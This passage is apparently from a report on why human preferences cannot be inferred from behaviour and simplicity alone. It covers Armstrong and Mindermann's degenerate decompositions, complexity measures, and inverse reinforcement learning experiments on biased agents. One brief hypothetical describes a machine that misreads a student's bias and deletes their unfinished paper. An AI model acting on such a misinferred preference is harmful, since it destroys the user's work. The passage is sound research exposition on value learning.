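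Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, which in the study of people corresponds to finding the policy. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists would be finished, but an observer of people would still have to divide the policy into a planner and a reward. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats an object as an agent with beliefs and aims. The preference stance treats the object as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that Dennett takes his stance to make prediction easier, while Armstrong takes it to find out what people want so that a machine can satisfy them. He does not think the split into planner and reward is a natural fact about the world.

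Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and for this they need the right split between laws and initial conditions, even if they have already predicted everything. Suppose we ask whether any missiles would have flown if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. The usual method is to change the initial conditions and apply the same laws. If the law is just a list of events, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so this theory implies that no missiles would have flown.

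Other participants in the debate found ways around the example. One noted that a sequence predictor doesn't need to separate laws from conditions. It could treat a recording of the codes going online as its latest data and forecast what follows. Another observed that the same physical laws turn each state of the world into the next, so the world's history contains a vast number of their inputs and outputs. By contrast, a person's planner acts on only one reward function, which nobody observes directly.

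The second observation identifies a real difference between physics and inferring preferences. A physicist can require the laws to work on states that instruments have measured, which excludes a theory that starts from a void. An observer of people has no measured rewards, so cannot impose a similar requirement on the planner. Kokotajlo's parallel also has little force against anyone who accepts its conclusion about physics. One participant thought that laws chosen only for brevity and accuracy probably would not answer questions about other circumstances correctly, and so did not see the parallel as a reason to reject the argument about preferences.

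### Bias as a second output

Armstrong's main positive argument is that the intended decomposition has to produce more than the degenerate ones. A program can use the intended pair to calculate both the policy and the **bias function**, which gives the size of the person's mistake in every state. For the degenerate decompositions, this function is constant and takes very little code to describe.

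He compares the two cases to compressed files. One file unzips into a picture and perhaps a small blank image. The other unzips into the same picture and a complicated image. The second file has to be larger if the complicated image is at least partly independent of the picture.

Kokotajlo thought this argument assumed its conclusion. If the shortest program for the policy already uses the person's wants and mistakes, the second image depends on the first, and the two files are about the same size. Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy. But he thought that anyone who believed this should support the claim, and that nobody having found such a way was evidence against it.

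*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong's shorter restatement, claims that human biases and preferences together contain more information than the full human policy. A commenter doubted this, because behaviour contains much that we normally consider irrelevant to what a person believes or wants. Armstrong replied that "humans are always fully rational" is a complete explanation of behaviour and strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

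A summary of someone's wants and main weaknesses may well be much shorter than the policy, as the commenter suggests, but it will not reproduce every action exactly. A decomposition must satisfy p(R) = π, so its planner also has to reproduce every slip of the tongue and every hesitation. Armstrong's reply is a stronger claim than Proposition 7, which allows the fully rational explanation to be slightly longer than one with biases.

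*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example of the missing information. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. The auctioneer first mentions a random number, which pulls the bid towards it, and then announces either milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". The person bids more for milk. At least six combinations of preferences and biases produce the same bids.

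| What the bidder wants | The bidder's biases |
|---|---|
| Milk chocolate | Anchoring on the number |
| Milk chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a price close to a number just heard | None |
| Dark chocolate | Anchoring, and being swayed by the words "sweet" and "sour" |
| Dark chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a close price | Being swayed by the words |
| Dark chocolate, with enjoyment that depends on the description | Anchoring |
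| Dark chocolate, with enjoyment that depends on the description, and the pleasure of naming a close price | None |

An obvious test is to let the bidder choose the random number. An anchored bidder who knows about the bias would pick the price they meant to offer, and one who doesn't would pick arbitrarily. A rational bidder who likes naming prices close to the random number would ask for a low one. If the bidder picks the price they meant to offer, the rational explanation must add a preference for naming one's own valuation when asked. Armstrong says this seems contrived only because we already assume that people want money and either see through anchoring or think the number irrelevant. His general result supports him, because the reward function built from the policy already includes whatever the bidder does in the new test. That behaviour therefore adds no more to the length of the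 rational explanation than to the length of the policy.

The six combinations show that choosing among explanations takes extra information, but the amount could be small. Given the table, 3 bits are enough to specify one of its rows.

### Counting the bits beyond the policy

The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, a standard theorem, shows more exactly where the two sides disagree. The analysis from here to the end of the next part is this report's own, and neither side framed the disagreement this way.

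Let π\* be the shortest program for the policy, and let d be the length of the shortest program that outputs the intended pair (p, R) when it receives π\* as its input. In symbols, d = K((p, R) | π\*). Since anyone who has the pair can compute the policy by applying p to R, the chain rule gives

K(p, R) = K(π) + d + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error whose size has a fixed limit, the same for every agent. As before, there are finitely many states and rounded rewards, so planners and reward functions are finite tables.

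K(p, R) can't be much more than K(π) + d, because the shortest program for the policy, followed by the d-bit program that turns it into the pair, is a program for the pair. A counting argument shows that K(p, R) can't be much less than K(π) + d either. Each short program for a compatible pair becomes a program for π with one added instruction, and π can have at most about 2^k programs within k bits of its shortest. Given π\*, we can list the pairs that these programs produce and identify one by its place in the list, which takes about k bits. So if the intended pair is only k bits longer than the policy, d can't be much more than k. Armstrong used a similar count in the debate when he noted that log₂ n bits are enough to pick one of n programs.

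The shortest compatible pair has the same complexity as the policy, give or take a constant, so d is, up to that constant, the number of bits by which the intended decomposition is longer than the shortest. Conjecture 9 is that d is large, whereas the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis requires d to be no more than a constant.

There are fewer than 2^(d+1) programs of d bits or fewer, so fewer than 2^(d+1) decompositions can be as close to the policy as the intended one. The intended decomposition is therefore one of at most 2,047 if d is 10, and may be one of about 10^301 if d is 1,000. Once an observer knows the policy, the simplicity prior gives the intended decomposition a probability of 2^(−d), to within a constant factor.

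Those limits may be so wide that we could not detect a d of a few hundred bits. Even a very small d would not prove Kokotajlo's hypothesis, which requires the intended pair to be shorter than every other pair, including its own negation.

### Does the evidence show that d is large?

In these terms, Armstrong's comparison with compressed files is a correct inequality. Let B be the bias function. A program can compute B from the intended pair, so

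d ≥ K(B | π\*) − O(1).

If describing the biases takes a million bits even given the policy, d is at least about a million. The NeurIPS reviewer questioned an assumption about B in Armstrong and Mindermann's draft, which amounts to requiring that K(B | π\*) exceed 5C. The hard part is showing that K(B | π\*) is large.

The amount of detail in human biases does not show that the explanation people would accept is longer than the shortest one. Regret in a state depends on the policy, the reward function and the environment. The observer already knows the environment, so anyone who has the policy and the reward function can calculate the regret. For example, an ordinary chess player who wants to win makes mistakes that differ from position to position in an intricate way, and a table of them would be enormous. But her policy already contains every move she would make, and a reward function that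 only scores wins, draws and losses is very short. These two are enough to compute the whole table, so K(B | π\*) is small in this case.

The same applies to anchoring. Suppose a woman offers $16 for a box of chocolates after hearing a high number and $8 after hearing a low one. Both bids are part of her policy. If the box is worth $12 to her, anchoring moved each bid by $4. If it is worth $16, her first bid was right and her second was $8 too low. Someone who knows her policy needs only the box's worth to her to calculate both errors, so the extra information in the bias function is information about the reward. Real people want many things and their reward functions may be very long, but only the length that remains once the policy is known counts towards d.

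A decomposition also includes a planner, which must specify what the person would do with any other reward function. For the chess player, it must specify how well she would play if she wanted to lose. This adds to d unless her actual play and her wish to win point to a simple answer. Neither Armstrong nor Kokotajlo estimated how much it adds.

Disagreement between people sets a firm but small lower limit on d. Suppose each of eight billion people would accept a different decomposition of the same policy. There are too few shorter programs to specify them all, so at least one decomposition needs 32 bits or more beyond the policy. If each person also gave a different answer on a thousand occasions, the figure would rise only to 42 bits. The true number may be far higher, but we can't show that from disagreement alone. Disagreement is also a problem for the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, because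 if Americans and Indians accept different decompositions of the same behaviour, at most one of the two can be the shortest.

There may also be an upper limit on d. A complete policy includes a person's answers to any question, even questions about her wants and mistakes. Nobody knows whether a page of instructions could be enough for questioning her and turning her answers into an account that people would accept. If such a page exists and is 3,000 characters long, then at eight bits per character d is at most 24,000 bits plus a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann object to relying on people's own assessments, because these change with how the questions are asked. The page could fix the wording and order of the questions, but the choice of wording would itself favour some accounts over others.

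A d of 24,000 bits would be negligible beside a policy of a billion bits, but it would still make Conjecture 9 true if the constants are a few hundred bits, and the simplicity prior would favour the degenerate decompositions by thousands of orders of magnitude. This makes the conjecture more plausible than its rival, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The conjecture holds if the intended account needs even a page of instructions beyond the policy, while the hypothesis needs that account to be the shortest of all compatible pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann have not shown that d is large, nor has Kokotajlo shown that it is small, and neither side has an estimate of d for any human being.

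### Would a good compressor find people's wants?

One reason to expect a small d is that well-organised programs are often shorter. A commenter on Armstrong's later work compared a program full of copied code with a shorter version that reuses a few general parts. A person's preferences might be one of those reusable parts. In ice hockey, for example, the teams switch ends for the second period. A description of each player's movements would have to change throughout, but a description based on what each team wants would only have to add that they had switched. The commenter argued that if people find it useful to think in terms of preferences, preferences should also be useful to a machine that searches for short descriptions.

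Armstrong doubted that the division that most shortens a program would be the one that separates preferences from everything else. People find that division natural because they have a theory of mind, a largely inborn ability to read the motives of others. A machine without it may divide behaviour differently. But he agreed that the commenter might be right and that the question deserved empirical study.

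Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity is not enough, partly because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not describe the person at all. He imagines a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings simulate many other worlds, including ours, and write out his policy in huge flaming letters. A program that runs this universe until the letters appear and then copies them might be shorter than any account of his brain. The program would take an immense time to run, so he thinks a prior that also penalises running time might suit finite minds better, though he is not confident.

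In another of Kokotajlo's cases, someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives where others can see it, and gives to ineffective causes. We could suppose that she does care and add a separate excuse for each fact, but it is much simpler to suppose that she wants other people, and herself, to believe she cares. If we conclude from this that she doesn't care, we are using something like Occam's razor to infer her preferences, and it seems to work. But if we think the longer explanation could still be true, we were misled by relying on simplicity. Kokotajlo leans towards the view that the razor works here, but does not claim that one case settles the matter.

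Kokotajlo also expects that a better science of the brain will explain behaviour with concepts we do not yet have. The simplest program for a person's behaviour would then probably have many parts, none of them clearly a planner or a reward. People would have to debate which parts a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. He thinks these debates might depend on philosophical questions that evidence could not resolve. Each way of sorting the parts would give a different decomposition, with its own value of d.

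## Would another measure of simplicity or another language do better?

Kolmogorov complexity ignores a program's running time, counts the planner and the reward function toward a single total length, and depends on a choice of language. Readers of Armstrong and Mindermann have suggested changing each of these features in the hope of making the intended decomposition the simplest.

### Counting running time

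The greedy decomposition is a short program but a slow one. The greedy planner compares the rewards of all the actions, and for each action the reward function R_π runs the policy to check whether the agent would take it. With 100 actions, the program runs the policy 100 times to choose one. A measure that counts running time might therefore rate this decomposition as much less simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Let α_p and α_R be programs for the planner and the reward function, l the length of a program in bits, and t the number of steps it takes to apply the planner to the reward. The first measure comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

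Kt(p, R) = the minimum of l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log₂ t(α_p(α_R)).

The second adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm:

KT(p, R) = the minimum of l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t(α_p(α_R)).

Both minimums are over all programs for p and R. Doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt, while each extra step adds one bit to KT.

Proposition 10 states that the degenerate decompositions are still among the simplest under both measures, though for two of the three this requires an extra assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

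The indifferent planner needs no extra assumption. It never reads its input, so running it takes about as long as running the policy. No other compatible pair can be much simpler under either measure, because applying its planner to its reward also computes the policy, and both measures count the time this takes.

For the greedy planner, the proof assumes that planners receive the source code of a program for the reward function. It then uses two wrappers:

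- W turns a program α for the policy into a program for R_π. Given a state and an action, W(α) runs α on the state and returns 1 if the result is that action, and 0 otherwise.
- W′ goes around the greedy planner. It checks whether the code it receives has the form W(α). If so, it runs α once and returns the result. If not, it compares the actions one by one as usual.

The wrapped planner chooses the same action as the greedy planner for every reward function, but with R_π it runs the policy only once. The same wrapping works for the anti-greedy planner.

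If planners can read source code, some could respond differently to two programs for the same reward function, as if a person's behaviour depended on how someone had written down her wants. The wrapped planner does not do this, but the assumption allows others that do.

Under Kt the assumption hardly matters, because without the wrappers, running the policy 100 times instead of once adds only about 7 bits (log₂ 100). Under KT, the same repetition adds 99 million bits if the policy takes a million steps. An observer who used KT and rejected the assumption could therefore dismiss the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions, but not the indifferent one.

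The proposition does not cover opposite rewards. Negating a planner and its reward adds two sign changes to each reward lookup. If each lookup and sign change takes one step, this at most triples the running time and adds less than 2 bits to Kt. Under KT, a planner that makes a million lookups becomes 2 million bits more complex, unless a programmer can avoid the sign changes, for example by replacing `max` with `min`. KT might therefore separate some accounts from their negations, but it would favour whichever takes fewer steps on a particular machine.

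Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate decompositions still rank near the top when the complexity measure includes running time. He replies that the intended decomposition might still be the best way to generate the policy under such a measure, and Proposition 10 does not rule this out.

He was interested in running time partly as a way to exclude programs that simulate a whole universe to reproduce one person's behaviour, but Kt penalises them only slightly. A simulation of 10^100 steps adds only 332 bits, so such a program still has the lower Kt if it is more than 332 bits shorter than the alternative.

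KT would exclude the simulation, but it could also exclude programs that specify the agent's goal. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code, including a 100-byte test for checkmate, train a neural network of a billion bytes by having it play chess against itself for a year. At 10^15 steps per second, the year of training adds about 75 bits to Kt, so both K and Kt favour the training code, which contains the goal. Under KT the training adds about 3 × 10^22 bits, while the finished network takes 8 billion bits plus the steps needed to choose a move. KT therefore favours the network, which need not have a separate part that specifies what counts as winning.

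### Penalising one part, or balancing the two

Some readers suggested limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would not help. If only the reward's complexity counts, the zero reward with the indifferent planner is the simplest pair. If only the planner's complexity counts, the greedy planner with R_π is about as simple as any.

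A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a compromise, with a heavy penalty on complicated rewards and a light one on complicated planners. To see what this does, let the penalty be uK(p) + vK(R), where u and v are positive weights and m is the smaller of the two. As before, K(p) + K(R) is at least K(π) minus a constant, so every compatible pair has a penalty of at least

mK(π) − a constant.

One of the degenerate decompositions comes within a constant of this. It is the indifferent one, which puts all the information in the planner, if the planner has the smaller weight, and the greedy one if the reward does. Changing the weights therefore only changes which degenerate decomposition does best.

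The same reader also wanted the person's actions to score well under the reward. This excludes the zero reward but not R_π, which gives every action the person takes the highest possible score. Another reader proposed looking for a simple reward that the planner pursues effectively, but noted that this tends to find simple intermediate goals, such as maximising entropy.

Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate decompositions that put nearly everything in one of them, but Armstrong and Mindermann construct others that can meet the requirement. They divide the states into two groups with a simple rule. In the first group, the planner ignores the reward and follows the policy from habit. In the second, it picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward function repeats the policy. Moving the dividing line shifts complexity between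 the planner and the reward in any proportion.

They concede that this may not be the simplest balanced pair. If one rule governs the person's behaviour in both groups of states, for example, the planner and the reward function may each have to contain it. But a programmer can avoid this duplication by cutting the shortest program for the policy in half. The planner stores the first half, and the reward function encodes the second half in its decimal places. The planner reads these digits, joins the halves and runs the result. The total length exceeds that of the original program by only a constant plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the original length.

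A rule about balance cannot separate good explanations from bad ones, as the case of Alice shows. She eats cake when she can see it and fruit when she can't. One explanation is that she likes fruit but gives in to visible cake. Her planner is then `if-visible cake best`, which ignores the reward when cake is visible and otherwise picks the better food. The divided planner works the same way. People accept this explanation because they recognise temptation, but it has the same form as one built to satisfy the rule.

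Armstrong and Mindermann add that most such suggestions they have heard come from a wish to get around their result rather than from a principled idea of what planners and rewards are like.

### Separating structure from accident

Algorithmic statistics, a branch of the theory of program length, offers a more principled way to divide a description in two. It looks for a program Q and an input y such that

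Q(y) = x and |Q| + |y| ≤ K(x) + a constant.

Q must also halt on every input. The **sophistication** of x is the length of the shortest Q that meets these conditions. Roughly, Q contains the structure of x, and y contains the details that have no pattern.

For a record of a million fair coin tosses, Q only has to copy its input, and y is the record itself. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, y is a compressed record of about 469,000 bits, and Q contains a rule for decoding it. Both records have low sophistication, although they take many bits to describe.

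If Q did not have to halt on every input, it could be a general interpreter and y the shortest program for x, so every object would have almost no sophistication. The greedy decomposition similarly puts the whole policy in the reward function.

Sophistication separates the regular parts of behaviour from the irregular parts. Although the equation Q(y) = x has the same form as p(R) = π, there is no reason to expect Q to match the planner and y the reward, because wants and mistakes can each be regular or irregular. Suppose a woman consistently bids more for dark chocolate than for milk chocolate, and also bids more after hearing a high number. The first pattern comes from what she wants and the second is a bias, but both recur across many bids and help to compress them, so both belong in Q. The remainder, y, would contain isolated slips of the tongue, but also wants with no pattern behind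 them, such as an attachment to a particular telephone number.

### Is there a natural language?

Another remedy is to keep Kolmogorov complexity but look for a better language. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much the choice of language can matter. He takes a string of a million random bits and an ordinary universal computer on which the string has no short program. He defines a second computer that prints the string if its input is 0 and, if the input starts with 1, runs the rest of the input on the ordinary computer. The second computer is also universal, but it raises the string's probability from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than one half.

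Müller tried to find a formal reason to prefer the first computer. The second can imitate the first by adding one bit to its input, while the first needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the second. This suggests that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. He therefore imagined a random walk in which each computer reads random bits and turns into whichever computer those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer could be that computer's weight.

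The walk does not settle, because Müller constructs an endless chain of computers along which it may wander and never return. Each computer in the chain imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable weights, but someone has to choose the set.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Anyone who describes objects with strings has to decide which string stands for which object, and a computable renaming of the strings gives an equally good scheme in which the objects can have different complexities. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer will face this ambiguity, and he thinks they must all fail.

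He also proves that if a set of computers has stable weights and stays the same under a renaming and its reverse, then a string and its renamed version have exactly the same probability. Swapping each planner-reward pair with its negation is such a renaming, and it turns each language into a mirror language in which every reward has the opposite sign. A set with stable weights that contained the mirror of each of its languages would therefore give R and −R exactly the same probability, so treating languages more even-handedly makes it harder to find the right sign.

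*Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) measures the complexity of short strings in a more practical way, by sampling the space of all possible Turing machines (simple idealised computers) instead of choosing one. This avoids favouring a single machine, but someone still has to decide how to read a machine's output. Müller gives this choice as another example of the renaming problem.

Another option is to allow only languages with short translations to and from some reference language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, reply that the reference language would still have to be chosen. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a simplicity prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The invariance theorem limits the harm that a bad choice of language can do to Solomonoff's predictor, but they show that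 it does not do the same for AIXI.

Their "dogmatic" prior gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. An agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a small threshold. It never learns that the punishment isn't real, because an environment without the punishment would produce the same observations for an agent that follows the policy.

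The language behind this prior can be close to an ordinary one. With a threshold of 1/1,000, any program from the reference language needs 10 extra bits to run in it. Translating in the other direction takes an interpreter plus descriptions of the policy and the threshold, which are short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. A rule that requires short translations would have to be very strict to exclude such a language.

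Exploration can help AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. One disobedient action would show that the threat is empty. Someone inferring preferences from behaviour has no such test, because all compatible decompositions give the same action in every state.

A designer could also build a model of human psychology into the language instead of looking for a neutral one. The intended decomposition might then be the shortest by a wide margin. But Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of a reasonable language would exclude this language, even if its vocabulary is sensible, just as it excludes the one that encodes the intended pair as "0".

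*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine. For human behaviour, choosing an encoding means deciding which psychological ideas get short codes. Such a code can settle what a person wants, as the word `tempted` did for Alice, but the evidence for it must come from outside the person's behaviour and a general preference for short programs.

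### Simplicity penalties in practice

Researchers use simplicity to choose among reward functions, but they fix the planner first. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay study agents whose rewards change over time. They assume the agent follows the softmax rule and the observer knows the transition probabilities. Infinitely many sequences of rewards still fit the same policy, and the researchers consider two ways to choose one.

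The first is to pick the sequence that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain it. They prove that this minimises the number of changes and runs in a reasonable amount of time.

They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward, using ten random sets of rewards. The algorithm found all five changes every time when given either the exact policy or 8 million recorded walks. With fewer walks, a simpler explanation was enough to fit the data, so the algorithm found only 3.5 changes on average with a million walks and 1.1 with 200,000.

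The second way is to assume that all the rewards are mixtures of a few fixed features, such as being at home or being near water. The algorithm searches for rewards that need as few features as possible, called a low-rank solution. This is hard to compute exactly, so the algorithm minimises a related quantity that is easier to compute. It recovered two features that closely matched the true ones, although they had to be aligned with the true features before the comparison.

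The recovered rewards also worked in new surroundings. After the researchers added barriers to the grid, they measured how well policies based on different rewards predicted the walks of an agent with the true reward. The recovered reward scored −1.2516, close to the true reward's −1.2495, while rewards from two earlier methods scored −1.3236 and −1.3546.

These penalties rely on the planner being fixed. If it could vary, both would favour a reward that is always zero, which never changes and needs no features. Each penalty is also the same for R and −R, because reversing the sign changes neither the number of switches nor the number of features.

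Rohin Shah took Armstrong's proof only as a hint that regularisation would fail too, but this can be checked directly for one common penalty. Suppose the planner is a neural network with the rewards among its inputs, and the penalty is the sum of its squared weights. Reversing the sign of every weight applied to a reward input turns p into −p and leaves the penalty unchanged. If the penalty on the reward function depends only on the size of the rewards, the two accounts have exactly the same total penalty.

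The empty explanation does even better if the penalty leaves out the network's constant terms, as it often does. For a given reward function, the weights applied to the rewards add a fixed amount to each unit in the first layer. A programmer can move these amounts into the constant terms and set the weights to zero, which makes the penalty no larger. The network then produces the same policy whatever the reward, so the reward function can be zero. Other penalties might not allow this.

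## What has to be added to behaviour and simplicity?

Every observer who has recovered a useful reward function so far has relied on more than behaviour and simplicity. Economists and computer scientists fixed the planner in advance, and a designer gave Alice's language a word for temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an addition a **normative assumption**, meaning one that favours one decomposition over another even though both produce the same policy. Observing the agent therefore can't confirm or refute it. The easiest way to write one down is to change the prior probabilities of planners and reward functions.

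Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who has to spell "normative". She gets as far as N, O, A, then swears, calls herself an idiot, blushes and looks at the floor. Anyone in the audience would conclude that she wanted to get the word right, because they assume that shame and regret are signs of failure. But to an observer who has only her policy, swearing and blushing are just more actions, and a planner that makes her blush whenever she gets what she wants explains them equally well.

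A machine that applied this rule carelessly might try to prevent shame instead of helping people get what they want. Labelling every instance of shame by hand would also be impractical. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions will let a machine judge many new cases. Simplicity becomes useful again here, because if some blushes are signs of failure, it is simpler to suppose that most are than to give each blush its own meaning.

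People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about which actions are irrational, including their own. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this agreement as trivial in everyday life but extraordinary in light of their theorems. Behaviour and simplicity do not determine which actions are irrational, so people who often agree must have something else in common, such as similar priors about what others want and what mistakes they make.

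One commenter on Armstrong's work noted that relationships and markets depend on people reading each other's intentions, but another replied that this works mainly between people who are alike. Even when people agree on what someone intends, their agreement shows only that they share an assumption, not that it is correct.

### Random and systematic errors

The most common normative assumption in recent inverse reinforcement learning is **noisy rationality**, under which the agent follows the softmax rule and chooses better actions more often. This excludes the negated account, in which the agent chooses worse actions more often. It also excludes the zero reward, unless the agent chooses all actions equally often.

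Random errors do little harm because they average out. In one of Armstrong's examples, a shopper values a cordless keyboard at $25, and each bid misses this value by a random amount with a standard deviation of $5. The average of 25 bids will usually be within about $2 of $25, and the average of 2,500 bids within about 20 cents.

Now suppose that before each bid the shopper hears a random number between 0 and 100, which pulls the bid a quarter of the way towards it. The average bid settles at

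¾ × $25 + ¼ × $50 = $31.25.

More bids make this average more precise but bring it no closer to $25. After 25 bids, the prediction from the theory that the shopper values the keyboard at $25 and makes only random errors is off by about six standard errors, so the observer has to reject that theory. Two theories remain. In one, the keyboard is worth $25 to the shopper, who suffers from anchoring. In the other, the shopper has no bias, and the keyboard is worth ¾ × $25 plus a quarter of whatever number came before the bid. Both theories include the random errors, predict the same bids, and have about the same length.

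A systematic error can also leave the direction of a preference unclear. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming noisy rationality doesn't settle which. In the slides for their talk, *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, the researchers credit Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the related objection that a machine can do no better than a person if it doesn't know how the person went wrong.

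An observer who knows about an agent's bias can learn more about its preferences than if the agent were rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so its choice does not show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer its preference.

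The softmax rule can also describe people who make no mistakes. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists get the same formula by assuming that people always choose the best option but respond to circumstances the observer cannot see. Suppose someone chooses tea three times out of four and coffee the rest of the time. If the coffees are mistakes, a helpful machine should always serve tea, but if they reflect moods the machine can't observe, always serving tea gives the person the wrong drink a quarter of the time. The formula fits the choices equally well in both cases, so the machine needs a further assumption about why the choices vary.

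### Choosing the biases or learning them

An observer could instead restrict the possible biases to a short list. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this with their six types of restaurant-goer, and their method inferred preferences reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann find this success unsurprising, because the list is so short and contains no planner that works against its own reward. They don't mean this as a criticism, since their theorem shows that any successful method needs some such restriction.

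The list also has to contain the right bias. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a machine wrongly attributes the student's missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The machine might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and delete the unfinished paper so that the student can write it again.

In 2019 the same researchers tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data instead. They simulated agents that moved around a grid with good and bad squares, where each move had some chance of slipping sideways. The agents had different biases:

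- An overconfident agent took the shortest route past a large penalty because it underestimated the risk of slipping.
- An underconfident agent made a long detour around penalties it was unlikely to hit.
- A short-sighted agent went straight to nearby rewards and never noticed the best one.
- Two agents discounted hyperbolically, like the inconsistent restaurant-goers. One stopped at a small reward on the way, and the other took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it.

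The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm. It predicted the agent's policy from a map and a reward function. The researchers could adjust the network to fit the policy for a given reward, or keep the network fixed and adjust the reward.

Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This excludes some strange planners but not the negated account, so a machine that adjusts the planner and the reward together still cannot distinguish R from −R. They tried two further assumptions to resolve this ambiguity. In one version, the machine was given the agent's reward in some of the tasks and could learn the planner from those. In the other, it was given no rewards, and the researchers biased the network towards optimal planning.

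Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the researchers lost far more accuracy by replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network that only approximated it, even when the machine knew some of the rewards. They recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

The accuracy problem came from the networks of the time, and Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as learned planners did. But better networks would not remove the need for assumptions. Someone would still have to tell the machine what people want in some tasks, or that people are close to rational. They also admit that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would make it harder to apply what a machine learns in one task to another.

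### People of known skill

More recent work avoids modelling biases in detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies several imperfect people who share the same reward function. The observer receives an upper limit on each person's regret and keeps every reward function under which each person's regret is within their limit.

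In an example invented for this report, Carla eats an apple at half her meals and bread at the other half, and Dan divides his meals equally between apples and cheese. As in the paper, the rewards are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose both really value only apples. Each then gets an average reward of 1/2 per meal when they could get 1, so the correct limit on regret is 1/2 for both.

| Candidate reward (apple, bread, cheese) | Carla's regret | Dan's regret | Does it remain? |
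|---|---|---|---|
| Only apples (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Only bread (0, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 1 | No |
| Only cheese (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Anything but apples (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes |
| All foods equally (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Together, Carla and Dan exclude rewards that neither could exclude alone. But "anything but apples", which is the opposite of the true reward apart from a change of scale, passes more easily than the true reward does.

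Observing a more skilful person can help rule out rewards. Eva eats apples nine times out of ten and bread otherwise, and her regret limit is 0.1. Under "anything but apples" she would earn 0.05 per meal when she could earn 0.5. Her regret would be 0.45, which is above her limit, so the observer can exclude this reward. Kim and colleagues prove that if a person behaves almost optimally and has a low limit, all the remaining rewards are close to ones that explain optimal behaviour. They also prove that observing a varied enough group can give the same result even if no member is near-optimal.

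A reward that values all foods equally can never be excluded, because no choice produces regret under it. Kim and colleagues call such rewards degenerate and need extra rules to avoid them. They also assume that the limits on regret are correct. If someone had told the observer that Carla's regret was at most 0.1, the observer would have excluded the true reward.

The researchers call their method model-free because it does not assume a probability for each action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it still contains a normative assumption, since a limit on regret is a claim about how well a person pursues what she wants. Nobody can work out that limit from her behaviour without already knowing her reward.

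### What people believe

A person's beliefs about the world also affect how she acts on her wants. Rawat and Rust survey methods that infer both preferences and beliefs by assuming that people maximise expected reward given what they believe. Even this strong assumption may leave the reward undetermined. In the earlier poker example, Alice either wants Bob's money or wants to please him by losing. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* sets out what a rational Alice would do.

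| | Alice expects to win the hand | Alice expects to lose the hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| She wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, an observer learns something about the combination of her wants and beliefs but nothing about either on its own. Watching her for longer may not help, because if she played aggressively earlier, she may have wanted money or thought that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not help either, since people have good reasons to hide both their poker strategy and their romantic interests.

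An observer could distinguish more combinations if more actions were possible, such as raising the bet. But a realistic account would also have to include more beliefs about Bob and more motives. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* gives this as a reason to doubt that a richer setting would make the problem easier. A commenter asked whether a machine could at least choose a policy that works reasonably well across the remaining combinations. It could not in this hand, because the two rewards are exact opposites.

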